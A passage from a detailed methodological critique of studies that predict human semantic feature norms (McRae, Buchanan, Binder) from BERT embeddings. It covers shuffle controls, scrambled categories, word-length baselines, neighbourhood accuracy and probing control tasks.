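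The Shuffle results do support what Herasimchyk and colleagues say about comparing raw scores across datasets. BERT scores 0.07 higher on the real McRae features than on Buchanan's. It also scores 0.04 higher on the shuffled McRae features than on the shuffled Buchanan features, although it encodes neither shuffled set. More than half of the 0.07 difference could therefore come from the structure of the datasets and the settings of the regression, rather than from BERT encoding the McRae features better.

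### The claim that shuffled features score nearly as well

Abdelhalim and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from the same experiment. Their paper explains what went wrong in two attempts to study how language models represent abstraction, one using attention patterns and the other property inference. They worry that engineers who compress or debug these models might rely on explanations that don't hold up.

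They write that shuffled features reached "nearly the same scores" as the real ones. Their own table, which repeats the 2025 figures, contradicts this:

| Norms | Real features | Shuffle | Shuffle as a share of real |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (F1@10) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 40% |
| Buchanan (F1@10) | 0.18 | 0.06 | 33% |
| Binder (ρ) | 0.74 | 0.30 | 41% |

Shuffled features score less than half as high as real ones on every dataset. The neural network's results from the earlier paper are similar, with shuffled features scoring 48%, 35% and 46% as high as real ones. Random variation is a poor explanation for the gap, because with 541 McRae concepts and about one correct feature each, repeating the shuffle would typically change their average F1@10 by less than 0.01.

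Abdelhalim and colleagues also write that the shuffled scores approached the methodological upper bounds. This is fair for McRae if the bound is the self-mapping score for shuffled features, where BERT reaches 0.10 out of 0.13. It doesn't fit Buchanan or Binder, where BERT gets a little over half the corresponding score. The scores for shuffled features are 37% of the self-mapping scores for real features on McRae, 27% on Buchanan and 33% on Binder.

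They infer from the contrast between Shuffle and Rand that predictability comes from the structure of the norms rather than their meaning. The limit on Rand's F1 undermines this contrast on the sparse norms. Structure is still a good explanation for the shuffled scores, since shuffled features have no meaning to predict. But with the same embeddings and method, the real norms score higher than the shuffled ones by 0.15 on McRae, 0.12 on Buchanan and 0.44 on Binder. The shuffled scores can't show that structure alone explains that difference.

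## What happened when categories were scrambled or ratings replaced by word lengths

Besides shuffling every feature at once, Herasimchyk and colleagues ran two narrower experiments. In one they scrambled only the category features of the McRae norms, and in the other they replaced Binder's ratings with differences in word length. The score hardly changed in either experiment, which they take as evidence that a good score doesn't depend on meaning.

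### Ravens as musical instruments

The McRae norms mark which features are categories. The first experiment replaces each concept's categories with the same number of random ones and leaves its other features unchanged. For example, *raven*'s three categories (bird, animal and scavenger) might become fruit, musical instrument and building. The combinations can be impossible, such as a building that is also a fruit. Partial least squares scores an F1@10 of 0.23 on the altered norms, compared with 0.25 on the original norms.

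Herasimchyk and colleagues expected a much larger drop. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to belong to the same category, so embeddings should encode categories better than most other properties. They conclude that corrupting essential linguistic knowledge doesn't change the results. Abdelhalim and colleagues repeat the finding and infer that the regression is insensitive to "semantic identity".

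### How far the score could have fallen

Whether 0.02 is a small drop depends on how many of the 7,259 concept–feature pairs are categories. Neither paper gives this number, but two other studies allow an estimate.

In *Conceptual Hierarchies in a Flat Attractor Network*, O'Connor, Cree and McRae (2009) removed the 177 category features from the McRae norms, leaving 2,349 of the 2,526 features. Twenty of the 21 largest categories, from animal (133 concepts) to fish (11), account for 611 concept-category pairs. The other 157 categories must add at least one pair each, which would bring the total to at least 768. But the true total could be lower, because the 611 pairs include categories that only two people listed for a concept, while the norms require five.

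The average number of features per concept gives a second estimate. Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, compared their own norms with McRae's on 415 shared concepts. Those concepts average 12.2 McRae features when categories are excluded, while all 541 McRae concepts average 13.4 when categories are included. If the 415 are typical, a concept has about 1.2 categories on average, which gives roughly 650 concept-category pairs in total.

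Both estimates put categories at around 9 or 10% of the pairs, so the experiment left about nine tenths of the norms intact.

Each correct feature adds about 0.085 to the F1@10 of an average concept. If the regression had predicted every category correctly before the change and none afterwards, with its other predictions unchanged, the score would have fallen by 1.2 × 0.085, or about 0.10, from 0.25 to 0.15. The actual drop was 0.02, a fifth of that, but because both scores are rounded, the true fraction could be anywhere from a tenth to three tenths.

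Randomising all the pairs in the full shuffle lowered the McRae score by 0.15, so randomising 9% of them should lower it by about 0.013 if the damage is proportional. Scrambling the categories lowered the score at least about as much as we would expect from corrupting the same number of any other features. Abdelhalim and colleagues fairly describe the total score as showing "no meaningful degradation", but this mainly reflects how little of the data changed.

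### Why the total can't show what happened to the categories

F1@10 counts the correct features in the top ten, whatever their type. If a category drops out, another feature takes its place, which may be correct.

A bird with 13 listed features might have four of them in its predicted top ten: bird, animal, "has feathers" and "has wings". Its F1@10 is then 8/23, or 0.35. After scrambling, the regression no longer learns to predict bird and animal for such words, so the next two features enter the top ten instead. If only one of these is a feature people listed, such as "has a beak", the bird has three hits and scores 6/23, or 0.26, which is three quarters of its original score even though both correct categories are gone.

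The drop of 0.02 corresponds to about one fewer correct feature for every four concepts. This could happen if the regression had predicted many of the real categories correctly, and other correct features replaced some of those lost. It could also happen if the regression had never predicted categories well, and the random ones made its other predictions slightly worse, since all features share the same 25 dimensions. Only the first case would be good evidence that BERT's embeddings contain category information, but both would give the same total score.

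### Scoring only the category columns

A better test would score the category columns separately. For each of the larger categories, such as "a bird", one could rank the held-out concepts by their predicted value and calculate how often a concept with that feature ranks above one without it. A prediction unrelated to the category would score about one half. If the real categories score well above one half and the scrambled ones close to it, the method is sensitive to the change that Herasimchyk and colleagues made. If both score close to one half, their criticism holds for categories.

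The scrambled categories should keep their original frequencies, because otherwise the comparison would also reflect the loss of common categories. Scoring the other 2,349 columns before and after scrambling would show how much of the 0.02 comes from damage to the remaining features. These checks require scoring the predictions differently, but no new regression.

The closest existing result comes from Oneata and colleagues, who trained a classifier for each feature and subtracted from its F1 score the score expected from a classifier that had learned only how common the feature is. Of the ten feature types, categories, visual motion and taste were the easiest to predict, and "is a mammal" was the best-predicted single feature across models. They didn't scramble anything, and they used embeddings other than BERT's input layer. Still, their results suggest that language-model embeddings probably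 carry category information, and that a per-feature score would probably fall if that information were removed.

### Category information in the other features

The experiment also removes less category information than it seems to, because a raven relabeled as a fruit is still listed in the norms with feathers, wings and a beak, as are the other birds.

The distinction between categories and other features depends partly on wording. Kremer and Baroni (2010), in *A Set of Semantic Norms for German and Italian*, followed McRae's coding scheme and noticed that it treats "carnivore" as a category but "eats meat" as a behaviour. They thought the two conveyed the same information, so they merged them. In the scrambled norms, a tiger could lose "carnivore" but keep "eats meat".

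O'Connor and colleagues trained a network to link category names to features, pairing *tool* with the features of a hammer in one trial and those of a wrench in another. Although none of the 2,349 features was itself a category, the trained network could account for people's ratings of how typical members are of their category.

Oneata and colleagues found that features tend to be easier to predict when their concepts mostly belong to one broad category. For example, the concepts that eat grass are mostly animals. The correlation is between 0.54 and 0.58 for the text-based models. A regression could therefore rely heavily on category information in the embeddings and still predict feathers, wings and beaks after the scrambling. The small drop could mean that the regression ignores meaning, but it fits equally well with the idea that BERT's embeddings mainly encode broad categories, from which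 the regression infers the rest.

### Replacing ratings with word lengths

In the second experiment, Herasimchyk and colleagues replace each human rating of a word on a Binder feature with the difference in length between the word and the feature's name. *Dog* has three letters and "vision" has six, so the new value is 3. They call this baseline CDiff, for character difference. As before, they use partial least squares to predict the values from BERT's embeddings.

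| Target (Binder words and features) | BERT, ρ | Self-mapping, ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Differences in word length | 0.71 | 0.73 |

They conclude that a nonsensical ranking can appear to share a lot of information with the embeddings, because rank correlation is unsuitable for some rankings. Their text gives BERT's score as 0.73 rather than 0.71 and reports that it doesn't differ significantly from 0.74. Since 0.73 is the self-mapping score in their table, they may have run the significance test on the wrong number. Even a correct test would show little, because two targets can have the same score for different reasons.

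On McRae and Buchanan, the length differences score 0.01, but F1@10 can't go much higher when nearly every cell is positive.

### A ranking that many words share

Why would length differences be so predictable? One reason is that the feature names are the same for every word. Take three words and four of Binder's features, with the number of letters in brackets:

| | pain (4) | vision (6) | cognition (9) | communication (13) | ρ of the fixed ranking |
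|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* (3) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1.0 |
| *love* (4) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.0 |
| *hammer* (6) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0.8 |
| Average | 1.0 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 0.93 |

The fixed ranking is the order of the averages: pain, vision, cognition, communication. It matches the rankings for *dog* and *love* exactly and reverses one pair for *hammer*, so a predictor that gives every word this ranking scores 0.93. As with the real ratings, a predictor can get a high per-concept score by using a ranking that many words share.

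But the example works so well partly because all three words are short. *Ambulance* has nine letters, so its length differences are 5, 3, 0 and 4, and the order becomes cognition, vision, communication, pain. The fixed ranking now scores −0.4.

Binder's 62 feature names are mostly short, and about 40 of them have four to six letters. The rankings of all 62 features for a four-letter word and a nine-letter word are almost opposite (a correlation of about −0.9). If the words in the dataset have lengths typical of English vocabulary, a constant predictor would score roughly 0.45. This estimate is rough, but it is far enough below 0.71 to suggest that the feature names explain only part of the result. The rest would have to come from information in the embeddings about each word's length.

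This depends on what "difference" means. The paper's overview table describes it as absolute, as in the example above, while the experiment's description just says "difference". If the values kept their sign, the features would have the same ranking for every word, from the longest name to the shortest or the reverse. A constant predictor would then score almost perfectly, and so would BERT. The reported 0.71 fits absolute differences much better.

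### A ceiling that is too low

The self-mapping score of 0.73 is harder to explain. Two words of the same length have the same length differences, so the matrix has only as many distinct rows as there are word lengths, almost certainly fewer than 20. A regression with k = 20 should be able to copy such a matrix nearly perfectly, even for held-out words, because the training set will usually include another word of the same length.

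Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest that the result has to do with ties, since many features have the same length difference. For *love*, "pain", "dark" and 14 other four-letter features all have the value 0. But ties lower ρ. If a prediction gives tied features slightly different values, perhaps through rounding errors, it puts them in an arbitrary order and can no longer reach 1. For a five-letter word, the maximum falls to about 0.96, which is still far above 0.73. Ties can't explain BERT's high score either.

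The regression may have become numerically unstable when k exceeded the number of independent patterns in the matrix, or the calculation may have included a step that the paper doesn't mention. Until the cause is known, 0.71 is also uncertain, and the small gap between BERT's score and the self-mapping score shouldn't count as evidence that BERT captures nearly all of the length information.

### Spelling in token embeddings

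Word length has little to do with what a word means, but a language model's embeddings may still contain information about it. These models receive text as tokens, each a whole word or a piece of one. Each token is given only as a number, which doesn't show its letters or how many it has. Several studies have nevertheless found spelling information in the embeddings.

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) reconstructed the exact spelling of up to a third of the vocabulary from the token embeddings of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two models from about the same time as BERT.

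Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, asked a simpler question: does a token contain a given letter? They trained a small neural network for each letter on sets in which half the tokens contained it. To stop the networks from exploiting similar forms, they kept words such as "stock" and "stocks" on the same side of the split between training and test data. Averaged over the alphabet, these were the F1 scores, in percent:

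| Embeddings | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| RoBERTa | 86.4 | 47.3 |
| BERT, uncased | 77.5 | 49.4 |
| GloVe, 300 dimensions | 67.6 | 49.6 |

Herasimchyk and colleagues use the uncased version of BERT, which does worse than the other two language models here but much better than random vectors.

Kaushal and Mahowald propose two ways models could learn spelling without seeing letters. One is through grammar. About 85% of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with 12% of all words, so an embedding that marks a word as an adverb also indicates that it probably contains a "y". Using only grammatical features and name types inferred from GPT-J's embeddings, their networks reached 61%, well above chance but far below the 93.7% from the full embeddings.

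Models may also learn spelling because software splits the same word into tokens in different ways. "Dictionary" may be one token after a space and two at the start of a line, and plurals and misspellings produce further splits. A model that learns spelling can connect all these versions. To test this, Kaushal and Mahowald trained simple word vectors on text in which they varied the splits at random for 5% of the words. The score for letters rose from 63.2% to 66.0%.

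### Word length in token embeddings

Length has received less attention, but Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that the embeddings of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku encode token length. They averaged the embeddings of all tokens of the same length, for each length from 1 to 14 characters. The averages form a regular curve, roughly a circle with an additional wave, and three dimensions capture 70% of the variation among them.

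The model also uses length information. Much of its training text has a fixed line width, so predicting the next token sometimes means predicting a line break. Gurnee and colleagues traced how the first layers add up token lengths to estimate the number of characters since the last break. When they replaced this estimate with the one for a different count, the model's line-break predictions changed.

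We can't assume the same for BERT. Its software discards line breaks before the text reaches the model, so they give it no reason to learn word length. BERT may still encode length indirectly, because long words tend to be rarer and often have endings such as "-tion" that go with particular kinds of meaning. Many of the words BERT splits into pieces are also long and rare, and the average of several pieces' vectors may look different from a single token's vector. That difference would give the regression a clue to length even if no piece encodes it.

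However, *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a linear classifier couldn't extract characters from the token embeddings of large language models. This result is relevant because partial least squares is also linear, whereas Kaushal and Mahowald used non-linear networks. But it doesn't rule out a linear signal for word length, because telling short words from long ones is much easier than predicting a word's third letter.

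Studies also disagree on whether more spelling information would help the models. Itzhak and Levy added it before training, and the model learned at nearly the same rate as without it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) instead adds vectors for a token's first 16 bytes to its embedding throughout training. This improved models with 40 million to 800 million parameters on both spelling and standard benchmarks. Ordinary embeddings therefore seem to learn some spelling, but less than a model could use.

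### Separating the shared ranking from encoded length

Herasimchyk and colleagues treat the score of 0.71 as a false positive because they consider length differences nonsense. They are right about whatever part of the score comes from the feature names. A constant predictor would get that part too, which is a flaw in the per-concept score.

It is wrong for any part that comes from word length. If BERT's embeddings contain information about length, a method that detects it has worked correctly, even though length isn't a semantic property. The mistake would instead be to assume that anything a regression can predict from an embedding must be part of a word's meaning.

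A control could separate the two explanations by giving each word the length of another word chosen at random, recalculating the differences and repeating the regression. The feature names and the range of word lengths would stay the same, so a constant predictor would score as before, but the embeddings would contain no information about the assigned lengths. If BERT still scored about 0.71, the shared ranking would explain the whole result. If its score fell to around 0.45, the embeddings must encode word length. BERT's predictions preserve more of the similarities between words for length differences than for random numbers, which favours the second outcome.

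The same reasoning applies to the comparison with the human ratings. A constant predictor would score an estimated 0.42 on the ratings and 0.45 on the length differences, so BERT's embeddings may add about 0.3 to each. If so, the similar total scores would mean that the embeddings help predict two real properties of words, their length and their meaning, about equally well.

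## Whether the mapping recovers properties or only similarity between concepts

A regression can score well on a concept's features just by using the concept's similarity to others, as when it predicts feathers for *raven* because other birds have them. Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that the method shows only that concepts that are alike in the embeddings are also alike in the norms, and that the mapping doesn't reveal the properties that make them alike. Their main evidence comes from a second measure, neighbourhood accuracy, which scores the similarities between concepts instead of their features.

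### Neighbourhood accuracy

The measure compares two feature vectors a and b by their cosine,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if the concepts share no features. For each held-out concept, the calculation has three steps.

1. Find the ten other concepts whose feature vectors are most similar to the concept's real vector.
2. Find the ten concepts most similar to its predicted vector.
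3. Count the concepts that appear in both lists and divide by ten.

Neighbourhood accuracy is the share of a concept's real nearest neighbours that the mapping predicts, averaged over all concepts. In an early mapping by Făgărășan and colleagues, the nearest neighbours of the predicted vector for *horse* were cow, ox, sheep and donkey. If these were four of the ten real neighbours of *horse* and the next six predictions were all wrong, *horse* would score 0.4.

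These are the scores that Herasimchyk and colleagues report for partial least squares, with the score expected from guessing added:

| Norms | Guessing | Rand | Shuffle | Word lengths | Real features | Real, self-mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Buchanan | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Binder | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

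The guessing column is based on the assumption that each concept's neighbours come only from the same test fold, which the paper doesn't specify. A McRae fold contains about 54 concepts, so each has about 53 possible neighbours. A randomly chosen concept is one of the ten real neighbours with probability 10/53, or 0.19. For Buchanan the probability is 10/443, or 0.02, and for Binder it is 10/52, or 0.19. All six scores for random and shuffled features match these values to two decimals.

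If the search had covered the whole dataset, guessing would score only about 0.02 on McRae and Binder and 0.002 on Buchanan. BERT would have beaten guessing roughly tenfold on noise in all three datasets, which is very hard to believe. The training scores also suggest that the search was within folds. On Binder, accuracy is 0.49 for the training words and 0.56 for the held-out words, although a regression should do better on words it has seen. This difference makes sense if each training word has about 480 candidates and each held-out word only 52.

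### The claim that shuffled features are competitive

Shuffled features score 0.19 for neighbourhood accuracy on McRae, which is what one gets by picking neighbours at random, and their scores on Binder and Buchanan are also at chance. The real features score twice the chance rate on McRae, about three times on Binder and eight times on Buchanan. Abdelhalim and colleagues nevertheless write that even shuffled features achieve "competitive" accuracy and approach their upper bounds, and they take this as confirmation that high scores reflect structural artefacts. The earlier paper, which has the same scores, more accurately calls the random results low.

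The shuffled scores don't generally come close to their upper bounds either. Those bounds, the self-mapping scores for shuffled features, are 0.23 on McRae, 0.07 on Buchanan and 0.47 on Binder. BERT's shuffled score is close to the bound only on McRae, where self-mapping itself barely beats guessing.

Guessing also affects comparisons between datasets. BERT's 0.18 on Buchanan is the lowest score in the table, but correct guesses are less likely there because each concept has eight times as many candidates as in McRae. Splitting the Buchanan norms into smaller folds would raise the score without changing the embeddings.

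Neighbourhood accuracy has some advantages over the other measures. Shuffled Binder ratings reached a ρ of 0.30, probably because the regression had learned the feature averages. On neighbourhood accuracy they score no better than guessing, since knowing that most words rate high on vision doesn't help to decide which words are alike. The measure also shows a larger gap between BERT and the self-mapping score. After subtracting the guessing rate from both scores, BERT reaches about 60% of the self-mapping score on McRae and Buchanan and 50% on Binder. By F1@10, it reached 93% on McRae. So the norms contain information about similarity that BERT's vectors don't supply, even with the same number of intermediate dimensions.

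The results for word lengths are less clear than Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest. Partial least squares predicts word lengths better than guessing on all three datasets, and their neural network scores 0.33 for word lengths on McRae, almost as high as its 0.36 for the real features. Yet they say that nonsensical values no longer seem predictable when measured by neighbourhood accuracy, apart from a small advantage over random features on Binder. The embeddings may encode word length, so good neighbourhood accuracy isn't evidence of shared meaning either.

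The self-mapping score for word lengths on Binder is 0.95, so the regression can evidently reproduce the pattern of length differences almost perfectly. The self-mapping ρ of only 0.73 in the earlier experiment therefore probably reflects a problem in the scoring.

### Why similarity can't identify features

Herasimchyk and colleagues give three reasons for separating similarity from knowledge of properties. First, the cosine between two vectors doesn't depend on which features produced it. Second, most pairs of concepts in the sparse norms share no features, so finding a concept's neighbours mostly means finding the few concepts that share any features with it. Third, embeddings and norms probably agree because things of the same kind both occur in similar contexts and share many properties. They therefore see the agreement as a correlation that doesn't explain what the embeddings contain.

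A short derivation makes the first reason precise. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that RRᵀ is the identity. Multiplying every feature vector by R rotates the whole feature space. For any two concepts i and j,

(yᵢR)·(yⱼR) = yᵢRRᵀyⱼᵀ = yᵢ·yⱼ.

Setting i = j shows that the lengths of the vectors stay the same as well. All cosines are therefore unchanged, and so are all nearest neighbours, but every feature can be different. Here is a made-up example with two features and a rotation by 45 degrees:

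| | Flies | Is dangerous | New feature 1 | New feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *robin* | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| *hawk* | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| *rifle* | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The rotation doesn't change the cosines, which are 0.71 between *hawk* and both *robin* and *rifle*, and 0 between *robin* and *rifle*. But the first new feature is (flying + danger)/√2, and the second is (danger − flying)/√2. *Robin* and *rifle* have the same value on the first new feature, although only the robin flies.

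Regression doesn't distinguish the two tables. If least squares gives the weights M for the original features, it gives MR for the rotated ones, so the predictions rotate with the targets, and the total squared error and neighbourhood accuracy stay exactly the same. The same is true of reduced-rank regression, and of partial least squares if the software doesn't rescale the columns. Neither measure can therefore show that an embedding encodes flying and danger rather than two mixtures of them.

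### What a regression on named features adds

The derivation is a good argument against using neighbourhood accuracy to identify properties, but it doesn't rule out that property inference can identify them, because a measure that can't detect individual features also can't show that they are missing.

The regression is trained on which concepts have which named features, as well as on similarities between concepts. To predict "flies" for a new word, it must find a direction in embedding space that separates *robin* and *hawk* from *rifle*. One can then test the "flies" column alone on held-out words. A rotation changes that column and so can change its score. F1@10 also depends on the named features, but it combines them all into one number.

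A linear regression that can predict both flying and danger from a word's embedding can also predict their sum and difference. Even perfect scores therefore show only that the properties can be recovered from the embedding, not that the language model represents flying and danger as separate properties.

The contrast between similarity and properties is also less sharp than it sounds. When there are more embedding dimensions than training words and those words' embeddings are linearly independent, the smallest weights that fit the data exactly give the prediction

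ŷ = xXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y,

leaving out the centring. Here xXᵀ contains the dot products between the new word's embedding and each training word's, and XXᵀ contains those between the training words. Each predicted feature vector is therefore a weighted sum of the training concepts' feature vectors, with weights that depend only on dot products, which are themselves a measure of similarity.

Even when a linear regression recovers a property correctly, it relies on the geometry of the embeddings, but it can do more than copy the nearest word's features. The weights it gives to training words can be negative and take account of how those words resemble each other, so the regression can pick up a small difference that runs through several groups of otherwise dissimilar words. Researchers need to test whether it recovers such differences or only the broad categories that dominate overall similarity.

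### Categories and their usual properties

The examples from Făgărășan and colleagues show how a mapping can seem to recover a word's properties when it has only identified the word's category. The predicted vector for *jeans* was closest to shawl, shirt, blouse and sweater, and its top features were "clothing", "different colours" and "worn by women". The mapping placed jeans in the right category but did not capture that they are worn on the lower body. For *seaweed*, the nearest concepts were shrimp, perch, trout and salmon. Its top features included "lives in water", which is correct although people hadn't listed it, and "swims", which is wrong.

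In 2015, Rubinstein and colleagues compared how well word vectors predict categories and other properties. They took the McRae features that apply to at least 25 concepts and removed those that restate a category, such as "has feathers" for birds. This left seven categories and thirteen attributes, mostly colours, sizes and shapes, plus "is loud", "is fast" and "is dangerous". They trained a separate linear classifier for each category and attribute on four kinds of word vector from before BERT.

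Of the four kinds of vector, the one that did best on attributes had an average F-score of 0.37 on attributes and 0.73 on categories. The best average on categories was 0.78. The best scores for individual attributes ranged from 0.21 for "is yellow" to 0.50 for "is dangerous", while every category scored at least 0.60 with all four kinds.

How common the properties are can't explain this gap. The attributes apply to 61 concepts on average and the categories to 42, so always answering "yes" would score about 0.20 on attributes and 0.14 on categories. The word vectors therefore add about 0.17 for attributes and 0.59 for categories. The attributes may score lower partly because people didn't bother to list some colours.

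Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that categories are easier to predict than attributes because their members share many other properties. Animals have legs and mouths and make sounds, but white things have little in common except being white. They checked this by correlating each property's column in the norms with its five most similar columns. The average correlation was 0.62 for categories and 0.32 for attributes. Weak signals for many shared properties could add up to a strong signal for the category.

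A more direct test is to copy the properties of the most similar training concept. Gajbhiye and Espinosa-Anke (2022), in *Modelling Commonsense Properties using Pre-Trained Bi-Encoders*, did this on an extended McRae dataset with labels for every combination of 514 concepts and 50 properties. Their example is the property of being eaten in summer. If the training data gives this property to apples, bananas, oranges and pears, a model can correctly predict it for peaches using only their similarity to those fruits.

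Copying properties from the nearest concept reached an F1 of 0.71 with word vectors from before BERT, and 0.72 with vectors from a version of BERT trained further on categories and general statements. BERT fine-tuned directly on the task scored 0.78, and an earlier estimate of human performance was 0.67. Similarity to a single concept is therefore enough to reach most of the fine-tuned model's score, which is only about 0.06 higher.

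They also tested the models on properties that didn't occur in training. BERT's F1 fell to 0.31, compared with 0.30 for always answering "yes". Training BERT on generic sentences beforehand raised its F1 to 0.51. The low score supports their concern about similarity, but it doesn't show that the earlier 0.78 came only from similarity, because this test is also harder. The model has to work out from a property's name which things have it. Standard property inference can't attempt this, since it has no weights for a feature that is missing from the training data.

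### Properties that cut across categories

Tigers, rifles and some drugs are all dangerous but otherwise have little in common. In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (2018), Sommerauer and Fokkens used properties like being dangerous to separate information about a specific property from general similarity. They reasoned that if a trained classifier finds the dangerous things but comparing whole vectors doesn't, the embedding probably encodes danger in some of its dimensions.

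They used word2vec vectors, which predate BERT, and norms for 638 concepts. They added more words and checked negative examples to the norms, so that a missing entry no longer counted as a "no". They inferred some labels logically (food almost certainly has no wheels) and collected others from online workers. The similarity method averages the vectors of the known positive examples and labels the n words nearest to that average as positive, using the best n for each property. The classifiers were logistic regression and a small neural network, which they tested on one held-out word at a time.

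The table gives F1 for part of their results. The column for always answering "yes" follows from the numbers of positive and negative examples.

| Property | Positive / negative examples | Always "yes" | Similarity | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| is dangerous, worker judgements only | 131 / 84 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
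| is used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| is made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| is black | 42 / 89 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| is red | 29 / 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| is yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

For "is dangerous", the classifier scores 0.30 higher than the similarity method. Sommerauer and Fokkens read large gaps like this as a sign that the classifier finds information that overall similarity misses. But the similarity method is a weak baseline, since it does worse than always answering "yes" on every property in the table except wheels. It seems to choose its nearest words from the embeddings' whole vocabulary, because n goes up to 1,000 and the largest of these test sets has only 428 words. If so, dangerous things far from the average get a "no" even when they are much closer to it than the harmless words in the test set. Sommerauer and Fokkens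 planned a fairer version, a classifier whose only input is the similarity to the average.

The gain over always answering "yes" is smaller, about 0.10 for "is dangerous" in both versions of the dataset. This gain is still good evidence that the embeddings contain relevant information, but part of that information may again be about categories. Many negative examples for "is made of wood" are animals and food, so a classifier can do well by recognising these groups. Sommerauer and Fokkens discount the high scores for wood and black for this reason. The version of "is dangerous" with only worker judgements is more balanced, and the classifier's score there drops only from 0.88 to 0.86.

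The clearest evidence that the mapping recovers properties, and not only similarity, comes from individual words. The classifiers labelled *rhinoceros* dangerous but not *giraffe* or *zebra*. They also labelled cocaine and hepatitis C dangerous, although weapons dominated the positive examples. The neural network correctly labelled *imitation pistol* as not dangerous, whereas a classifier relying on overall similarity would group it with the weapons. These are selected cases and don't show how often the classifiers get such distinctions right.

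Other results fit the category explanation better. Sommerauer and Fokkens trained classifiers on words that name only an animal or only a food, then tested them on words such as *chicken* and *rabbit* that can be both. The classifiers recognised only the dominant meaning, although the researchers had expected them to find both. In a wider comparison across the original norms, properties were easier to predict when the words that share them had similar vectors. The rank correlation between that similarity and F1 was 0.52 for logistic regression and 0.59 for the network.

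Ranking things within a single category removes much of this problem. When Grand and colleagues ranked animals along their lines for size and danger, knowing that they were all animals couldn't help predict the order. Dolphins and alligators, for example, are similar in size but differ in how dangerous they are. The lines for different features were nearly at right angles (84.5 degrees on average), so the method wasn't just using one general ordering. The median correlation of 0.47 with human ratings therefore suggests that embeddings encode some properties beyond broad categories, though smaller groups, such as big cats or farm animals, could still explain part of the correlation.

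### What later models show

Oneata and colleagues found the advantage of categories in newer language and image models too, not only in older word vectors. They also found that models trained only on images predict properties about as well as language models do, including non-visual properties such as what an object is for. An image model can learn to recognise hammers, and the classifier can then learn from the norms what hammers are for, even if the image model doesn't encode that function. A good score on a functional property can therefore come from recognising the kind of object.

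Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, studied how four small instruction-tuned language models use categories and similarity. They told the models that a category was "daxable" and asked whether another thing was too. They made up the word, so the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. Half of the 4,032 pairs joined a category with a real member, such as bird and penguin. The other half joined a category with a non-member that was either similar (bird and bee) or dissimilar (bird and cabinet).

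The models gave the answer that fits the category in 79% to 90% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. But they were also more likely to say "yes" when similarity was higher (the rank correlation was 0.26 to 0.42 for one measure of similarity and 0.59 to 0.68 for another). Rodriguez and colleagues located the parts of the models' internal representations that control these answers and found category membership and similarity entangled there.

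## Which comparisons can show that an embedding carries a property

Holding out words prevents a regression from memorising their properties, but a good score can still come from how common the properties are, from the word's category or from its spelling. Researchers test these explanations with controls that repeat the experiment without one possible source of the score. A control that works in one kind of experiment can measure something different in another, which has caused some confusion about random features.

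### Control tasks and selectivity

The best-known control comes from research on grammar. Researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to label each word in a sentence, for instance as a noun or a verb, using a model's internal vectors. If the probe is accurate, the vectors may encode parts of speech, or they may only identify each word, with the probe having learned which label that word usually gets.

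Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 real ones and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. If *dog* drew "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence, in training and in testing. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define

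selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

These are their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

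All four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network also learns nearly all the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors encode grammar. Limiting the probe to ten dimensions, much as a small k limits partial least squares, raised selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe, didn't make the large network more selective.

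Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both the real tags and the random ones.

### Concepts that appear only once

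The control task works because words recur. If a share s of the words in the test text also occurred in training, and guessing is right with probability c, the highest expected accuracy on random tags is

s + (1 − s)c.

Feature norms have one row per concept, so a held-out concept never occurs in training. This means s is 0 and the maximum falls to c, however powerful the regression is.

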